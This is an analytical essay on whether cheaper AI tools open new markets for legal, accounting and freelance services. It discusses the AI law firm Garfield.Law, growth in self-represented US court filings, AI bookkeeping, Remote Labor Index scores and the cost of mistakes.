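Many small businesses go without legal help. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, surveyed more than 10,000 small businesses for a 2021 report. About a third had a legal issue each year. A quarter used professional help with their legal issues, while about half tried to deal with them alone or did nothing. 10% thought lawyers were cost-effective.

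In the United States, low-income people get no help or not enough with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed*. The free legal aid organisations that the corporation funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask for help.

None of these figures measures how many people would pay $500. A single person qualifies for this legal aid with an income of up to $19,950, so $500 is more than a week's income for anyone eligible. Someone in that position may badly need a lawyer and still be unable to pay a price that covers the lawyer's time. Small businesses are more promising customers, though price isn't their only obstacle. The Legal Services Board also wants the government to help owners recognise when they have a legal problem. In an American survey by LegalShield (2026), 65% of small-business owners called cost the biggest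 barrier to legal help, but LegalShield sells legal plans, so it has a reason to publicise that answer.

Mukunda cites two trials as evidence of what happens when firms get advice they had lacked. In a trial of 432 small Mexican businesses, subsidised consulting raised employment by 50%, and the gains lasted five years after the programme ended. At Indian textile factories, consulting raised productivity by 17%. These gains are impressive, but the advice came from human consultants, and the Mexican owners didn't pay full price. The Kenyan owners who got an AI adviser did no better on average than those who didn't.

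Accountants don't seem to be testing how many new clients lower fees would bring. Fees for tax preparation and planning have risen by nearly 8% in a year, according to industry figures that the accountant Blake Oliver cites in *AI Does Two Years of Bookkeeping in Four Hours*. He thinks clients pay for judgement and for someone to call when the tax authority writes to them, so cheaper data entry doesn't lower the fee. That may be true of existing clients, but the rise makes hiring an accountant even less worthwhile for the freelancer with $300 of tax to save.

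### A law firm that charges £7.50 for a letter

Garfield.Law charges much less. It launched with five employees, according to the Law Gazette, and helps businesses in England and Wales recover debts of up to £10,000. The user uploads invoices and contracts, and the AI writes the letters and court documents. A polite reminder costs £2 and the formal letter before a court claim costs £7.50, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*. Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares “£7k in 5 minutes” debt recovery* reports that one transport consultancy recovered about £7,000 for £7.50 in fees.

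Garfield is a law firm regulated by the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and the regulator's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* describes the safeguards. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. The AI takes a step only after the client approves it. The AI can't propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases.

In 2026 Garfield won its first trial, for a freelance human resources consultant whose client owed her £7,000. The AI prepared the claim, answered a counterclaim and drafted four witness statements. Garfield then hired a junior barrister for the hearing, which depended on an oral agreement. He called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

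The Law Gazette reports that after just over a year, Garfield's users had started more than 600 claims and recovered £500,000. That is about £830 per claim, too little to justify many hours of a solicitor's time, so Garfield seems to have found a market that solicitors weren't serving. That market is still small, since one £7.50 letter per claim would have brought in about £4,500 in total. Garfield would need many more users, or higher charges for later stages, to pay five people.

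In 2025 two-fifths of its users were law firms, most of them chasing their own unpaid bills, and the rest ranged from sole traders to very large companies. These customers were mostly not too poor to hire a lawyer. Many could have paid a solicitor, but the debts were too small to justify the fee. Meeting this kind of unmet demand brings in new work but doesn't necessarily make a firm less dependent on wealthy customers.

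Garfield's founder says in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* that other small law firms can also use it to take on more small debt claims without hiring. After the High Court ruled in 2025 that unqualified staff couldn't conduct litigation even under a solicitor's supervision, some firms asked Garfield about using AI instead of those staff. If firms make that switch, they may keep the saving while their employees lose work.

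Few similar firms exist. The regulator has since authorised LawFairy, which advises on immigration, but LawFairy follows fixed legal rules and doesn't use generative AI (Legal Futures, *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*). Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, found no other country licensing AI-based firms in the same way.

### Going to court without a lawyer

The best data on customers who don't hire a professional come from American federal courts. For two decades, people represented themselves in about 11% of civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share had reached 16.8% by the 2025 financial year. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

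Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. Self-representation grew in the types of cases where it was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and barely changed in patent and product liability cases.

AI may not be the only cause of the rise in self-represented filings. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points to rising consumer debt and defaults, and notes that these filings also rose after the 2007 financial crisis. But that rise was only about 13% over six years, while filings are now nearly 80% above the long-run average.

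Most of the new self-represented plaintiffs don't seem to be people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, self-represented plaintiffs filed about 2,270 more cases a quarter, while plaintiffs with lawyers filed about 1,020 fewer. Even if all of those 1,020 cases had been filed without a lawyer instead, they would explain less than half of the increase. More people could have switched if law firms took on new clients in their place. But in civil rights cases both kinds of filing rose, and in the other category he studied closely, cases with lawyers began to decline before ChatGPT's release.

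The new plaintiffs haven't had much success, even with professional-looking complaints. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that showed signs of AI writing and 53.6% of the others, though the AI-style complaints cited far more legal sources. Cohen-Sasson found no difference in how often plaintiffs won. He couldn't observe who used AI, and people with weak cases may be more likely to use it, perhaps because no lawyer would take them on. The results don't show that AI made anyone's case worse.

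Shah and Levy's model explains why a client might still switch. A person hires a lawyer if the better result and the saved effort are together worth more than the fee. Suppose a lawyer would add $1,500 to a client's expected award and spare her work that she values at $800. The lawyer is worth $2,300 to her, so she pays a $2,000 fee. If AI reduces the value of the saved effort to $300, the lawyer is worth only $1,800 and she files alone. She would hire a lawyer who used AI to cut the fee to $500. But if AI also narrowed the difference in results to $100, the lawyer would be worth only $400 to her, and she would still file alone.

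British figures suggest that using AI for legal help is no longer unusual. In JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), 233 of the 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute had discussed it with a chatbot. Many had problems with housing, debt or work that legal aid mostly doesn't cover, so some probably wouldn't have had a lawyer anyway.

### Owners who keep their own books

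A café owner may find it easier to replace her bookkeeper with AI than her lawyer. Oliver gave an AI agent two years of statements from nine bank accounts. It sorted 2,200 transactions and missed six, two of which were real errors. The job took about four hours instead of the several days he would once have needed. The agent also found a line of credit he hadn't known about and flagged it for him to decide what to do.

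Oliver is an accountant and knew how to answer, so the café owner would probably need longer. If she spent five hours a month on her books, valued her time at $40 an hour and paid $360 a year for AI, the work would cost her $2,760 a year. That is $2,558 less than the hypothetical practice charges, even after it passes on its own AI saving. The practice can't charge as little as $2,760 because its labour alone costs $3,200 per client.

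It is much less clear how many owners have made this change. The Census Bureau reports what firms use AI for, but not whether they used to pay someone else to do that work.

### Freelance projects that AI can finish

Freelance writers on Upwork lost a little work soon after ChatGPT appeared, but AI was far less capable then, so their losses are a poor guide to demand now.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whether AI could do whole freelance projects without help. They collected 240 computer-based projects, including product design, architecture, video and data analysis, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The median project cost $200 (the average was $633) and took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept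 it as at least equally good. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

| AI agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The last three scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The increase is very fast, but a score of 41.3% doesn't mean freelancers will lose 41.3% of their income. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking with the client or joining a team, which many freelancers do. The score also counts small and large projects equally. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects, but those made up only 1.2% of the total value.

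Trying AI first can also save a client money, depending on what the attempt costs. If AI passes 41.3% of the time and the client hires a freelancer whenever it fails, the client saves money on average only if an attempt costs less than 41.3% of the freelancer's fee. That is $83 for a project at the median price of $200 and $261 for one at the average price of $633. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the spending limit was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5.2 used the full $150, it would be worth trying on the $633 project but not on the $200 one. This assumes that AI does equally well on both, which is plausible because the center found that success rates didn't fall for projects that took people longer.

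The calculation also leaves out the work of checking the result. The evaluators could compare the AI's version with a professional's, but a client who hires nobody can't. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. When the center had an AI judge check the work, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. Clients who can't judge the work themselves still have a reason to pay a freelancer, who may well use the same AI and charge less than before.

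### Licences and responsibility for errors

Licensing rules protect professional firms from unlicensed competitors, but not from customers who do the work themselves. A company needs approval to conduct lawsuits for English clients, which took Garfield eight months to get, but a café owner can ask a chatbot how to sue a supplier without any approval.

People who use AI for legal problems may have no clear way to complain if something goes wrong, according to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*. A professional firm can also make mistakes with AI, but a client who loses money as a result can make a claim against the firm. The large law firm Pinsent Masons misled the High Court in 2026 after relying on an AI system's search results, and then referred itself to its regulator.

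Consumers want this protection from AI services too, along with human oversight. Research for the board, described in Legal Futures' *LSB exposes “expectation-reality gap” with legal AI*, found that these demands conflict with keeping the service affordable. In the lease example, an hour of checking by a lawyer, at a cost of $150, would use up the entire profit on a $500 job.

### Routine work and costly mistakes

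Whether a customer should do the work herself depends on how much she saves and what a mistake would cost. The table uses invented figures, apart from the bookkeeping costs already worked out:

| | Reminder about an unpaid bill | A year's bookkeeping | Shop lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's fee | $100 | $5,318 | $2,000 |
| Doing it with AI, including the owner's time | $10 | $2,760 | $200 |
| Saving | $90 | $2,558 | $1,800 |
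| Cost of a serious mistake | $200 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Extra risk that cancels the saving | 45 percentage points | 13 points | 1.8 points |

An owner can safely send her own reminders unless AI makes serious mistakes nearly half the time. For the lease, hiring the lawyer is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a serious mistake by more than 1.8 percentage points. If the lawyer charged $500, a reduction of just over 0.3 points would be enough, so cheaper help is especially valuable where mistakes are costly.

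The lawyer may not want to offer the $500 lease, though, because her liability for a bad lease doesn't shrink with her fee. If she makes $150 on each one, a $100,000 claim wipes out the profit from 667 leases, compared with 167 when she made $600 on each. Insurance spreads that loss over time, but the insurer will charge her for the extra jobs. This may keep some missing markets from opening, even if AI makes the drafting almost free.

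This problem is much smaller for small debt claims. Court procedure is difficult enough that many owners want help, and the £10,000 limit keeps down the likely cost of a mistake.

Customers can also do most of the work themselves and pay a professional to check it. The café owner might keep her own books with AI and pay the practice $1,000 for an annual review. If she is an existing client, the practice loses more than four-fifths of her fee and needs more than five such reviews to match what she used to pay. If she never had a bookkeeper before, the whole $1,000 is new revenue.
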